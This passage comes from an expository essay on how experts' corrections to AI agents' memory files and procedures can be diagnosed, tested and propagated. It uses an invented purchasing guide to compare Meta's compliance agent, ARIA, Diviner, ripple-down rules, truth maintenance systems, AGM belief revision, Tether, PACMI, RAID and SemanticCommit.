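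The model did each of the eight tasks once with the original procedure, once with a paraphrase of it, once with a version adapted to tables, and once with no procedure. None of the telltale mistakes appeared in the 32 runs. In the first row, for instance, the model calculated 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 17 every time.

In an earlier pilot, the model chose almonds at $7.40 instead of $3.20 on one task and reported $36.80 instead of $20.00. It made this mistake with the original procedure and with the version for tables, but not without a procedure. Cao ran 18 more trials to look for a pattern and found one further error, again with the original procedure, in which the model paired an item with another item's price. All three errors in the study occurred with a procedure in the prompt. But 42 of the 59 runs included a procedure, so if errors were random, all three would occur in those runs about a third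 of the time. Cao draws no conclusion about the cause.

The evidence is limited in other ways. Cao used a single model with 8 billion parameters and ran each case once. The tasks were short, and the prompt contained everything needed to solve them alongside the procedure. With a full price list available, the model could correct a poor instruction, or it may have mostly ignored the instruction. In the previous section's formula, η, the probability that the agent follows a stale entry, was close to zero. (In the tests of TEPA, by contrast, a fixed program acted on whatever the memory supplied.) An agent on GitLab has to discover the facts page by page, over as many as 30 steps, and a bad instruction at the start may keep it from reaching the page that would correct the instruction. Cao proposes making the current evidence harder to reach while keeping the task solvable, which would test this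 explanation directly.

The study also draws on real changes in web design. In *TimeWarp* (2026), Ishmam and Marino rebuilt a wiki, a news site and a shop in the styles of successive periods of the web. The older versions use older, simpler forms of HTML, which can make them easier for an agent that reads the page's code. The modern ones rely more on visual elements, such as an icon in place of a labelled search button. Cao had earlier developed a program, with help from an AI assistant, to search for almonds and rice crackers in six versions of the shop. The third version needed new code to read titles and prices, and the fourth needed code to handle an icon button and to tell results from recommendations. In the fifth, the program had to press Enter because it could no longer find a usable search button. The sixth needed no further change. According to Cao's records, the written procedure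 stayed the same throughout.

That procedure contained a warning against relying on button positions or on the identifiers in a page's code, which probably helped it to last. The case doesn't show that an agent could use the procedure across all six versions, because the program never loaded it and people made the final choices. It does suggest that "at the top right" will be the first part of E2 to go stale, possibly at the next redesign, while "Pick a supplier" could stay correct through several. Deleting "at the top right" would make the entry last longer, but the agent would then have to look for the button on every order. The company could instead keep the phrase as a hint that the agent may ignore, provided that something else confirms that the right form has opened.

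## How an expert's correction becomes a tested edit

A gate can confirm that the right form has opened, but nothing on the purchasing site would show that E4 is wrong. Recognizing that error takes someone who knows the company's suppliers. Suppose the agent orders printer paper from Norda, and the head of purchasing replies that Norda is preferred only for hardware. A colleague would understand the reply at once, but it doesn't identify which text to change.

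Narrowing E4, the obvious edit, may not be enough or may be premature. The company may already keep a list of preferred suppliers for each kind of goods, which the agent never opened because E2's only instruction is to pick a supplier. If so, E2 needs a step for checking the list, or the agent will make the same mistake with other suppliers. Or the warehouse manager may believe that Norda is preferred for everything because it delivers fastest. Until the manager and the expert agree, changing E4 would only record the most recent opinion.

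Even when E4 is clearly at fault, the remark leaves open who should supply paper and whether toner counts as hardware. A model that turns the remark into an entry may guess the answers.

### Diagnosing the mistake

In September 2026 Meta described an agent that helps its specialists with compliance assessments, which used to take them days of research. The agent works from more than 200 text files. Position files record how the company interprets a particular question and where that interpretation stops applying. Other files define terms or set a test that a case must pass before the agent applies specialist knowledge to it. Routing indexes list which files apply to which kinds of case.

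Meta keeps procedures, which it calls recipes, in separate files. A recipe lists the steps of an analysis and the knowledge files to load at each step. Facts about compliance go only in the knowledge files, which contain no steps. Under this scheme, "Norda is preferred for hardware" would go in a knowledge file and "look up the preferred supplier for these goods" in a recipe.

The engineers first tried to diagnose the fault behind a correction from the form of the conversation. If the expert supplied information, they assumed that the files lacked it, and if the expert redirected the agent, they assumed that the procedure was wrong. This didn't work, because an expert may make the same kind of remark about different faults. The remark about Norda supplies information, so the engineers would have diagnosed missing knowledge even if the list of suppliers already contained that information.

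The current system extracts each correction, along with a record of every file the agent loaded and when and how the agent used it. It then reads the files and checks whether they gave the agent what it needed to get the answer right.

- If they did, the recipe is at fault.
- If they didn't, there is a gap in the knowledge files.
- If the experts disagree about the right answer, people have to discuss it.

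The test gives a clear result for E4 if no other file mentions Norda. If the store holds both E4 and a correct list of suppliers, the result is less clear. The right answer was available, which points to the recipe, but E4 is still false and someone should correct it too. A model can also make a random mistake when its facts and procedure are both sound. The system would then attribute the mistake to the recipe and might add an unnecessary instruction. Running the original case several times before editing anything would help expose such mistakes, but Meta doesn't mention doing this.

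### Checks before the edit takes effect

Once the system has a diagnosis, several agents work in parallel to examine the possible effects of a change, looking for conflicts with existing positions, duplicated material, gaps in the tests and other files that depend on the text. They then propose the smallest edit that would fix the problem, such as adding "for hardware" to E4. Meta says an expert can review such an edit in 30 seconds. A small edit also avoids the losses that occur when a model rewrites a whole store.

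The edit then goes through five checks:

1. A separate agent reviews only the changed text, without knowing the reason for the change, and looks for contradictions and cases that the edit would break.
2. An ordinary program checks the structure of the files. It rejects broken references, oversized files, duplicate identifiers and circular dependencies.
3. The agent repeats the case that prompted the correction, without being told that it is a test. A judge, also a separate model, compares the result with the expert's original feedback and doesn't see what changed.
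4. The agent runs through a regression suite, a set of past cases that show whether an edit has broken anything that used to work.
5. A human expert reads the edit and the test results, and decides whether to accept it.

If the edit fails the third or fourth check, the system tries again. After a failed regression test, it also receives a description of what went wrong. Once the expert accepts the edit, the original case and its correct answer become part of the test suite.

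The reviewing agent isn't shown the reason for the edit, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. But if it runs on the same model as the agents that proposed the edit, it may misread a sentence in the same way they did, even when they share no text. In that case, Meta's claim that the reviewing agent cannot inherit their blind spots is too strong.

The repeated case is also a narrow test. If the edit to E4 said "Do not order from Norda", the agent would stop ordering paper there and the case would pass. Only an order for hardware would show that the edit went too far. The suite therefore needs cases where the expert's correction applies and cases where it doesn't, and a single correction usually supplies only one kind. A reviewer would add an order for keyboards, which should still go to Norda, and ask the head of purchasing where to order toner.

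### What "zero regressions" means

After six weeks of development, Meta reported that assessments took minutes instead of days, that experts found the agent's output useful "almost all the time", and that there were no regressions. It gave no figures for usefulness and didn't say how many experts, assessments or corrections the results covered. InfoQ's *Meta's Recipe for Building Agents as "Organizational Second Brains"*, a news report on the system, also attributes the results to Meta's own evaluation.

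The absence of regressions follows partly from the design. The system sends back any edit that breaks a case in the suite, so every accepted edit has passed the suite. It may still have broken cases outside the suite. If a suite contained 100 cases drawn at random from the agent's work and an edit broke none of them, the edit could still break up to about 3% of all cases, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03). A suite made up of benchmark questions and past mistakes isn't a random sample, so even that limit doesn't apply.

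Retrying weakens the evidence further, because if the system is given the cases an edit broke, it can adjust the wording until those particular cases pass. Withholding some cases from the system would give a fairer test. Where several answers might be acceptable, a model also judges whether the agent has passed, and it may accept a plausible mistake.

The test suite can become outdated. Suppose an old case expects a 6,000-euro order to go to finance. If the company raises its threshold to 10,000 euros, the correct edit to E1 will fail that case. Meta requires future edits to preserve corrected behaviour but doesn't explain how experts retire a case when the policy changes. Unless someone recognises that the case is wrong, the old threshold will stay in place.

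### Asking an expert during the work

Meta's agent has checkpoints where an expert can step in, but the system edits its files afterwards. An earlier system, ARIA, asks for help and updates its store while it works through a stream of cases. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ARIA at TikTok Pay, a payment service, where the agent had to decide whether a new customer was the same person as someone on a watchlist.

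After ARIA's model makes a provisional decision, it answers questions about its evidence, its assumptions and its knowledge of the relevant rules. It then rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If its confidence is moderate or low and it hasn't used up its allowance of expert questions, it asks an expert. This might not catch E4, because an agent that reads "Norda is the preferred supplier" in its own guide may be highly confident when it orders the paper.

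ARIA turns the expert's answer into one or more dated entries and searches for existing entries on similar subjects. A model compares old and new. If the new entry replaces an old one, ARIA marks the old one "superseded" and links it to its replacement. If the new entry only casts doubt on the old one, ARIA marks it "potentially outdated". All other entries are "valid". To choose which entries to use for a case, it calculates

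score = *W* · exp(−λ(*t* − *t*ᵥ)) · *S*

Here *W* depends on the entry's status and is 1 for a valid entry, 0 for a superseded one, and a separate value for a potentially outdated one. The current time is *t*, and *t*ᵥ is when a person last validated the entry or its status last changed. The parameter λ sets how fast old entries lose weight, and *S* measures relevance to the case.

Under these rules, marking an entry as potentially outdated can make the agent more likely to use it, because marking resets *t*ᵥ to the present and so restores the entry's full recency score. Suppose marking an old entry lowers its weight from 1 to 0.5, and age has reduced its recency score to 0.3. Marking it then raises the product of its weight and recency score from 0.3 to 0.5. Keeping separate dates for validation and for changes of status would avoid this.

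ARIA can ask what a correction means, which is its best feature for a case like E4. In an illustrative example, the store requires the spelling of Chinese names to match exactly. An expert then allows small variations in common names if the dates of birth match exactly. ARIA asks whether the new rule replaces the old one or is an exception to it. The same question about Norda would stop the agent from deleting the preference when the expert only meant to limit it to hardware.

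He et al. ran ARIA on 11,846 real cases in date order, of which only 156 were true matches. The table converts their reported rates into approximate counts for systems using GPT-4o. The last three systems could ask experts 1,000 questions or received equivalent information in advance.

| System | True matches found, out of 156 | Other customers wrongly flagged, out of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance from experts | 110 | 4,046 |
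| Experts' guidance loaded in advance | 130 | 2,967 |
| Questions when a simple confidence score was low | 136 | 2,510 |
| ARIA | 139 | 2,308 |

ARIA found only three more matches than the simpler way of choosing questions, but it raised about 200 fewer false alarms. It flagged more than 16 innocent customers for every true match, and a flag typically stops someone from opening an account. With no limit on questions, it asked 3,121 and still missed nine matches.

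Other tests suggest that an expert's reasons are worth recording. When ARIA was allowed 100 questions, it found 130 matches. When it could ask for the correct decision but not for rules or explanations, it found 124 and raised about 330 more false alarms. Removing the step that resolves conflicts between entries had a similar effect. On a public set of contract clauses, He and colleagues reported 63.6% accuracy for ARIA with 2,000 questions, compared with 48.7% for GPT-4o alone. In that test, a language model played the expert.

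ARIA's update procedure doesn't rerun old cases. A correction takes effect as soon as the system stores it. This helps with the next customer, but if the correction makes other decisions worse, someone has to discover that later.

### Diviner and the choice of what to edit

Engineers who keep large computer services running also correct stored procedures after mistakes. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta uses to find the causes of failures in the systems that rank and recommend content. After an incident, a model compares the record of the agent's investigation with the cause that engineers eventually agreed on. The system groups recurring mistakes and looks for the smallest part of its knowledge that could be changed to fix them. As the table shows, it has more kinds of knowledge to search than the compliance system, which has recipes and knowledge files.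 The purchasing examples are invented.

| What went wrong | What Diviner changes | A similar fault in purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure was missing or incorrect | A skill, which explains how to do one check | The agent has no instructions for checking a supplier's category |
| Checks were missing or in the wrong order | A workflow, which connects the skills | The agent picks a supplier before it knows what the goods are |
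| Evidence was unavailable or hard to use | A tool | The supplier search doesn't show categories |
| The stated scope or owner was out of date | The registry, which records where each skill applies | The ordering steps still list an office that has closed |
| A past case was missing or misleading | The graph of past incidents | One order from Norda serves as a precedent for all goods |
| The judge repeatedly scored cases wrongly | The scoring rules | A test still expects paper to come from Norda |

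The last row covers the possibility that the agent was right and the test was wrong, which partly addresses the problem of stale tests. The person responsible for the affected part can reject or change any diagnosis.

Before an edit reaches that person, Diviner runs the old and new versions on the same past incidents. Both runs use the original alert and the tool responses saved at the time, without anything engineers learned later. Any difference in the results should therefore come from the edit or the model's randomness. A purchasing team could do something similar by saving the prices, stock and supplier lists that the agent saw with each order. If the team reran an old order with today's supplier list, it couldn't tell whether the guide or the list had changed the result. However, Ghosh and colleagues note that permissions, delays and overloaded services may affect a live investigation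 but not a replay.

The process had completed more than 100 cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. The people responsible accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, but weaker proposals had already failed the earlier checks, so this isn't the success rate of the model's first drafts. Quality scores for updated skills were 20% to 40% higher than before. Ghosh and colleagues caution that few incidents had occurred since the updates and that the mix of incidents may have changed. They say their results do not establish that the updates improve future investigations. Showing that would require comparing the old and new versions on later incidents that weren't used to write or test the edits.

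In a separate experiment, the complete Diviner system scored 11 percentage points higher at finding the exact cause than the same Claude model without it (confidence interval 3 to 20 points). The experiment tested skills, tools, planning and evidence checks together, so it doesn't show how much corrected knowledge contributed.

### Updating runbooks without replay

A runbook is a document that tells engineers how to handle known faults. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tested a simpler way to correct runbooks at Amazon Web Services. When a support ticket arrived, an agent consulted the runbook and suggested a response. After engineers resolved the ticket, another agent compared that suggestion with what they had done and proposed edits to the runbook. Engineers reviewed the edits, but the study describes no replay or regression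 tests.

The comparison assumes that any difference reveals a gap in the runbook. Meta's diagnostic test would first check whether the runbook already contained the answer. Without that check, an agent that overlooks a correct instruction may propose adding it again, and each extra copy can go out of date. Human review did catch at least one mistake, a proposed step to check a log file that didn't exist in that service.

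Over 17 weeks, the system handled 232 tickets for a team of eight engineers. The paper's text gives the number of runbook changes as 28, but its weekly tables add up to 49, including 28 in the first phase. The runbook grew by a third, from about 61,000 words to 82,000, while its language became slightly less specific by a rough measure. The average time to resolve an automated alarm fell from 2.7 days in the first week to 0.7 days in the eighth, then rose to 8 days or more in two later weeks. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that these measures don't convincingly show that the system led to more or better updates, although the engineers liked it.

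Their experience also shows that reviewing can lapse. The engineers made two changes to the runbook in two busy weeks, when they received 48 tickets, and only one in two quieter weeks, so lack of time wasn't the whole explanation. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updates. They also advise against letting the agent read its own feedback directly, because the agent may come to rely on its mistakes, as it did with E4.

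### An older method built on exceptions

Long before language models, a medical computing project in Sydney had trouble turning experts' remarks into rules. Its expert system, GARVAN-ES1, applied hand-written rules to add clinical comments to laboratory reports. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced the difficulty of maintaining it to the way experts explain themselves. They argued that experts always justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification is accurate only in its context. The head of purchasing, for example, mentioned hardware because the agent had ordered paper, and might have objected to Norda's delivery times if the order had been urgent.

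Their solution, ripple-down rules, keeps each correction with the case that prompted it. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert leaves the rule alone and adds an exception beneath it. For the purchasing example, the rules might be:

- **Rule 0.** Always: no preferred supplier.
- **Rule 1**, an exception to rule 0. If the goods are for the office: Norda. *Stored case: an order for keyboards.*
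- **Rule 2**, an exception to rule 1. If the goods are not hardware: no preferred supplier. *Stored case: the order for printer paper.*

The program starts at rule 0 and works down through the exceptions. The last rule that applies gives the answer. If no rule covers a case, the expert adds an alternative instead of an exception. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes the alternative as an "else" clause. Its system also stores a copy of the software agent's state at each correction.

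To create rule 2, the expert compares the paper order with the keyboard order stored under rule 1. The new condition φ has to separate them:

φ(paper order) = true and φ(keyboard order) = false

The condition an expert adds in a correction must distinguish the new case from the stored one. "The goods are not hardware" can distinguish an order for other goods from a hardware order, but "The order is for the head office" can't distinguish two orders that were both for the head office. The stored cases, called cornerstone cases, also serve as a regression suite. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, quotes Compton and Jansen's instruction to check all of them after every change.

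The condition "the goods are paper" would pass the same check, but the agent would then send the next order for pens to Norda and need another correction. The method keeps edits from breaking the stored cases, but it doesn't determine how broad an exception should be. The expert has to decide that, and may see the right boundary only after several mistakes.

Richards reports that in commercial use, experts took about a minute on average to add a rule, even in systems with thousands of rules. Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* describes one laboratory that built more than 16,000 rules and processed over six million patient reports. The pathologists there wrote the rules as a small addition to their normal work.

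The method also has drawbacks. In its pure form, nobody deletes or changes a rule, so mistakes remain under layers of exceptions. In versions that can give several conclusions at once, an expert may have to correct the same mistake in more than one place, although commercial software can add the extra exceptions automatically. If one set of rules uses the conclusions of another, a change to one set can make the two inconsistent. Richards describes this problem in a version called nested ripple-down rules, and the link between E1 and E3 creates a similar problem.

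In one extension, the program kept a record of the values that had occurred with each conclusion and warned the user when a new case fell outside them. If every previous Norda order had been for hardware, an order for paper would have triggered a warning, which might have stopped the order before an expert saw it. The developers found they needed filters to suppress irrelevant warnings, such as one about ovulation for a male patient.

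### Which protections survive in prose

Ripple-down rules need conditions that a program can check, such as the category or price of an order. Much of what an office knows doesn't fit into such fields, so people write it as prose for a language model to read. The company can still use several good habits from ripple-down rules by keeping the paper order with the corrected E4, asking the expert how that order differs from earlier ones, and archiving the old wording.

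Rule 2 can change the answer only for cases that reach rule 1 and meet rule 2's condition. An exception written in prose isn't guaranteed to have only local effects, because the model reads the new sentence along with everything else in its context window. A sentence about hardware might lead the model to treat an order for laptops differently when it applies E3, even though nobody intended that. Regression tests can find such effects, but they can't rule them out.

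Passing a stored case also tells you less about an agent than about a rule program, because a rule program gives the same answer every time, whereas a model may pass a test once and fail it the next time. If an edit makes the agent fail a certain case 10% of the time, there is still about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it will pass ten runs in a row. It would take 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. In its account, Meta doesn't say how many times its agent repeats each test.

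The work per correction also grows instead of staying constant. Suppose each correction adds one case to the test suite and the company reruns the whole suite after every edit. After 500 corrections, it will have made 500 × 501 / 2 = 125,250 runs, even if it runs each case only once per edit. Testing a sample would take fewer runs but miss more failures.

Storing entries in separate files and using a program to select them can restore some of the protection. An edit to a file can't affect the answer to a case unless Meta's routing indexes select that file or the agent opens it some other way. For stronger protection, the company could keep its preferred suppliers in a table with one row for each category, which a program looks up before the model sees the order. Adding "hardware: Norda" would then leave the row for paper unchanged, though the model would still have to decide whether toner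 is hardware.

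## What else must change when one entry changes

When the company raises its threshold to 10,000 euros, someone replaces the figure in E1. That edit doesn't change E3, so the agent still reads in E3 that a 6,000-euro order needs finance approval because it is large under E1, although it no longer is. A person would notice this in a guide of four entries, but in a store with hundreds of pages, software has to find the entries that relied on the old figure. This is easier if the files list their dependencies, as Meta's do.

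### Keeping the reasons with the conclusions

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records why it holds each belief. A belief can have one or more justifications, each listing the other beliefs it rests on. The program labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. For the purchasing guide, the record might look like this:

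- **A.** Orders above 5,000 euros count as large (E1). *Justification: a memo from finance.*
- **B.** Large orders need finance approval. *Justification: company policy.*
- **C.** A 6,000-euro order is large. *Justification: A.*
- **D.** A 6,000-euro order needs finance approval (E3). *Justification: B and C together.*

The guide has no entry for B. E3 takes it for granted, and the gap shows only when someone writes the justification out.

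Suppose finance withdraws its memo. The program then works through the consequences:

1. It labels A "out", because A has lost its only justification.
2. It looks up every belief that lists A. C has no other justification, so C goes out too.
3. It looks up every belief that lists C, and D goes out.
4. It leaves B alone, because B never depended on A.

An entry that is out isn't necessarily false. The program no longer has a reason to conclude that a 6,000-euro order needs approval, but it has no reason yet to conclude that the order doesn't. If a budget freeze also required approval for everything above 3,000 euros, D would have a second justification and would stay in. In that case, a program that deleted every entry connected with the old threshold would lose D by mistake.

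Doyle's system also allowed a justification to depend on the absence of a belief. E4 could rest on one order from Norda and the absence of any entry naming another preferred supplier. As soon as someone added such an entry, E4 would go out, even though nobody had edited E4 itself. The system didn't accept circular support, so an agent that ordered from Norda because of E4 could not then use that order to justify E4.

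### What the AGM demands leave open

Doyle's program follows whatever reasons people or other programs give it. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked a more general question in 1985, which was what any rational change of belief must look like. Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, is still the dominant one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences *K* that includes everything that follows logically from them. Its main demands on revising *K* by a new claim *p* are, in plain words:

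- Accept the new claim.
- Stay consistent, unless the new claim contradicts itself.
- Give up no more than necessary. If *p* doesn't contradict *K*, give up nothing.

AGM usually builds a revision from two simpler steps:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

The first step, contraction (÷), removes enough beliefs that *K* no longer implies the opposite of *p*. The second adds *p* and its consequences.

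Suppose nobody has told the agent about the new threshold, and finance returns a 6,000-euro order with a note that it needs no approval. This contradicts the agent's beliefs that such an order is large (C) and that large orders need approval (B). The agent has to give up E3 and either B or C. It can drop C and conclude that the threshold has risen, or drop B and conclude that large orders no longer need finance's approval. Either way, it accepts the note, restores consistency and keeps as much as possible, so these demands don't determine which belief it should drop.

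AGM leaves the decision to a selection function, which picks the beliefs most worth keeping. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in reasoning. A general policy such as B would normally rank above a fact about one size of order, so C would be removed. But a text file doesn't contain a ranking, so somebody has to supply one. Even if the agent removed the right entry, it wouldn't know the new threshold, since any figure from 6,000 euros upwards is consistent with the note.

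Giving up no more than necessary can also leave a stale entry in place. The new threshold doesn't contradict E3, because a 6,000-euro order might need approval for some other reason. Whether to remove E3 depends on how it got into the guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who hold the same beliefs about a politician's vote for different reasons, and who disagree once one belief turns out to be false. The table applies this reasoning to three invented guides.

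| What the guide holds about a 6,000-euro order | What remains after "this order is not large" |
|---|---|
| It is large. It needs approval. | It needs approval. |
| It is large. If it is large, it needs approval. | The guide doesn't settle the matter. |
| It is large. It needs approval if it is large, and only then. | It doesn't need approval. |

Before the change, all three guides had the same logical consequences. Logicians call such a list of independently held sentences a belief base, as opposed to the full set of everything that follows from it. A memory file is a belief base, so the consequences of editing one line can depend on which lines its author wrote down.

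### Should removed beliefs come back?

AGM makes a further demand on contraction, called recovery:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

If someone removes a belief and then puts it back, every belief lost with it must return too. This rule is meant to ensure that a removal takes out no more than necessary, but it is the most disputed part of the theory.

The standard objection to recovery imagines a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later a reliable source confirms that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must now believe again in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either. A contraction that satisfies recovery must keep the conditional "if she had a child, she had a son", so the belief in a son returns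 once the reader accepts that she had a child, and the belief in a daughter returns in the same way.

A belief base avoids this problem because nobody wrote the conditional down as a separate belief. A truth maintenance system also avoids it, by restoring a conclusion only when a reason for it holds again. If finance reinstated its old memo, C and D would rightly come back. If the company instead decided that 6,000-euro orders from one department were large, the program would have no reason to restore the 5,000-euro threshold for everyone.

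*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey, lists two other criticisms of AGM that matter for a memory store. AGM always accepts the new claim, so an agent that followed it would accept a wrong threshold from a supplier's email. It also places few limits on how one change should affect the next, and a store goes through many changes. Under later theories, an agent can reject the new claim if the existing beliefs have more weight, which again requires somebody to assign the weights.

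### What prose leaves out

E3 is helpful because it names E1, but most notes in an office guide don't name other entries. Suppose another entry reads "Allow two extra days for standing desks." An employee wrote it because a set of desks costs about 6,000 euros and finance takes two days to approve an order. The entry mentions neither a threshold nor finance, so a search for "5,000" or "approval" won't find it. It doesn't contradict the new threshold, but it will make the agent order desks earlier than necessary, perhaps for years.

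Without the reasons, a maintainer can't tell whether the entry depended on E1, or whether another reason, such as slow delivery, still supports it. A model would have to guess at what the employee knew when writing the entry.

Most agent memories don't record which evidence supports each conclusion. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) compares several well-known systems and finds no such links in Mem0, A-MEM or Zep. *Generative Agents* kept pointers from each general conclusion to the records behind it, but had no way to work out what to withdraw when a record proved false.

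### Writing the link down at the time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that a conclusion's dependencies are easiest to see when someone first draws it. Their system, Tether, is for agents that publish software packages and similar objects after checking them. A library may pass its check because a model it uses passed, and the model may have passed because the key that signed it was valid. If the owner later revokes the key, the announcement names only the key. The record that the library passed was true when the agent wrote it, and it shares no words with the announcement.

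Tether adds one field to each record of a check. The field lists the exact versions of the objects that the result depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, an ordinary program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a result depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the program changes the result from "passed" to "unsettled", and the agent has to check again. The program never changes a pass to a failure, just as Doyle's "out" doesn't mean "false".

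The researchers tested this on simulated chat histories in which a failure and its consequences were many sessions apart. When the failure was upstream, an agent with the same kind of records but no links published 62% of the faulty objects, compared with 0.3% for Tether. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than an approach that checked everything. Discarding all past results after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. When the agent without links could see its entire memory, it still published 25% of the faulty objects, so retrieving too little was only part of the problem.

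These figures depend on the user mentioning each dependency in the session where the agent did the check. Under that condition, Tether recorded 99.8% of the true links. When users mentioned the dependencies in separate sessions, it missed more of them, and the share of faulty objects published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. A missing link leaves a stale result in place, while a false link only causes an unnecessary check. Newer versions also cause unnecessary checks, because Tether withdraws a result even if the update was harmless, and withdraws it again at every reading.

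A second system, from a group with the same first author, applies truth maintenance to ordinary notes (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in *PACMI*). It marks each note as active, in need of verification, historical only, or superseded. For the purchasing guide, the old E1 would become superseded and E3 would need verification. A past decision to send an order to finance because of E3 would become historical only, so the agent could still explain the decision later without repeating it in new cases.

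On 300 questions about 100 invented cases, PACMI gave 3 wrong answers. It gave 11 when the researchers switched off the step that passes changes along the links, but the difference was not statistically significant. They used McNemar's test, which normally compares answers question by question. If it did so here, the result is possible only if the two versions failed on entirely different questions, so that following the links corrected 11 answers and spoiled 3 others. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, so the experiment tested what a program can do with a correct map of dependencies, but not how a company would get one.

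### One correction spread across a dictionary

Some stores are structured so that entries depend on one another. Engineers at Bosch, for example, build long codes from shorter symbols to name the thousands of tests that a computer chip undergoes. If the dictionary explains the symbol GLS1 as "glass layer 1" when it means a high-precision glass layer, the description of every test whose code contains GLS1 is wrong. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAID, an agent that takes one correction and tries to make all the others that follow from it.

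An expert usually corrects the description of a whole test, so RAID must infer which symbol the expert meant and whether the edit changed a meaning or only the wording. It then proposes a new definition of the symbol, a search for other tests that use it, and an instruction for rewriting their descriptions. The expert approves each step before the next one starts, and nothing enters the dictionary without approval.

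In purchasing, an employee who sees a needless approval would probably correct E3, not E1. RAID would work backwards from that correction to the threshold. But as with finance's note, the correction wouldn't contain the new figure, so the employee would have to supply it.

Guo and colleagues tested RAID on RxTerms, a public list of drug names built from ingredients, doses and forms. One language model wrote correct descriptions of the ingredients, and another introduced 240 errors into them. The researchers gave RAID each faulty description with its correction, as if an expert had edited it. Eighty of the edits changed only the wording, so they should not have affected other entries. RAID correctly classified the intent of 239 of the 240 edits. For the 159 edits that it spread, it found all 2,744 entries that needed attention, along with 139 that didn't.

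All 139 came from six edits and had the same cause. RAID's search matched parts of words, so a correction to tretinoin also brought up isotretinoin, a different drug, and a correction to rutin brought up the cancer drug ibrutinib. A later step was supposed to skip entries that didn't need changing, but it caught the problem for only one of the six edits. The agent rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct. In real use, an expert would have had to spot and reject those rewrites.

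RAID could have avoided this mistake by using the dictionary's records of which symbols make up each name, which is how the researchers knew which entries each edit should affect. Instead, RAID had a model write a text search. The study also doesn't compare RAID with any other system, so it can't show how much the agent improves on an ordinary lookup. And RAID runs on GPT-5-mini, the same model that wrote the correct descriptions, so its rewrites may have seemed more accurate than an expert would judge them to be.

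Four Bosch experts then tried RAID on a company dictionary, making at least two corrections each. They rated how well it captured their intent at 4 out of 5. They also wanted it to check more related entries. For example, a change to GLS1 should prompt a check of GLS2 and GLS3, and a change to one symbol should prompt a check of others that engineers use with it or that describe the same physical part. RAID couldn't follow these connections because the dictionary doesn't record them. But the experts also worried about how far a change would reach, and they found it slow to review the proposals one by one.

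### Showing the conflicts and leaving the decision to a person

An instruction file or a list of remembered facts has no symbols to follow. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SemanticCommit, an interface that looks for conflicts in such lists by meaning. When a user types in new information, the software searches for related entries through a graph of the people, things and ideas the entries mention. A model then marks each related entry as a direct conflict, an ambiguous conflict or no conflict, and explains why. The user can also have the model propose rewrites, but always decides what to do with each flagged entry.

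In one example, a financial assistant learns that a student has become enthusiastic about cryptocurrency. SemanticCommit flags an older entry recording that the student admires Warren Buffett's approach to investing. No record links the two, so spotting the connection depends on knowing that Buffett has condemned cryptocurrency. The conflict is debatable, since people can admire an investor and ignore some of his advice.

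The researchers tested the search on four lists of 30 to 65 entries, using 78 changes whose conflicts they had marked by hand. SemanticCommit found 1.6 times as large a share of the true conflicts as a model that read the whole list at once, but a larger share of its warnings were false. The two methods scored equally on a measure that combines both kinds of error. The researchers had chosen this balance after pilot users told them that a missed conflict was a disaster, but that they could dismiss a false warning at a glance.

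Twelve people then used both SemanticCommit and ChatGPT Canvas, a general tool for editing a document with a model's help. With each tool, they had to fit three new pieces of information into a list of 30 entries.

| | SemanticCommit | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |
| Average edits | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Edits the participant started one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |
| Participants who ran out of time on one change | 5 | 4 |

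With SemanticCommit, six participants always looked at the conflicts before changing anything, and five went straight to the proposed rewrites. Nine said it gave them more control. Participants didn't report a heavier workload, although they spent longer and had to approve more. In 18 cases, Canvas failed to find any conflicts, and in nine of these the participant accepted the result without looking further. On eight occasions, Canvas replaced or heavily rewrote the document, which is also a risk when a model rewrites its own memory.

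Five participants using SemanticCommit skipped parts of the list that it hadn't flagged, even though most had said they didn't trust a model without checking. A tool that finds more conflicts can therefore make people less likely to notice the ones it misses.

The study measured what people did and how they felt, but not whether their finished lists were correct. More edits could mean more careful work or more unnecessary changes. Both tools used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer one might miss fewer conflicts.

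### Recorded links or a model's search?

| | Links recorded with the entries | Conflicts found by a model |
|---|---|---|
| What it can find | Consequences many steps away, even with no words in common | Conflicts that nobody thought to record |
| What it misses | Any dependency without a link | Anything the search doesn't retrieve or the model doesn't recognise, including entries that are out of date but contradict nothing |
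| What it flags wrongly | Entries that have another good reason, or that a harmless update doesn't affect | Entries that look related but aren't |

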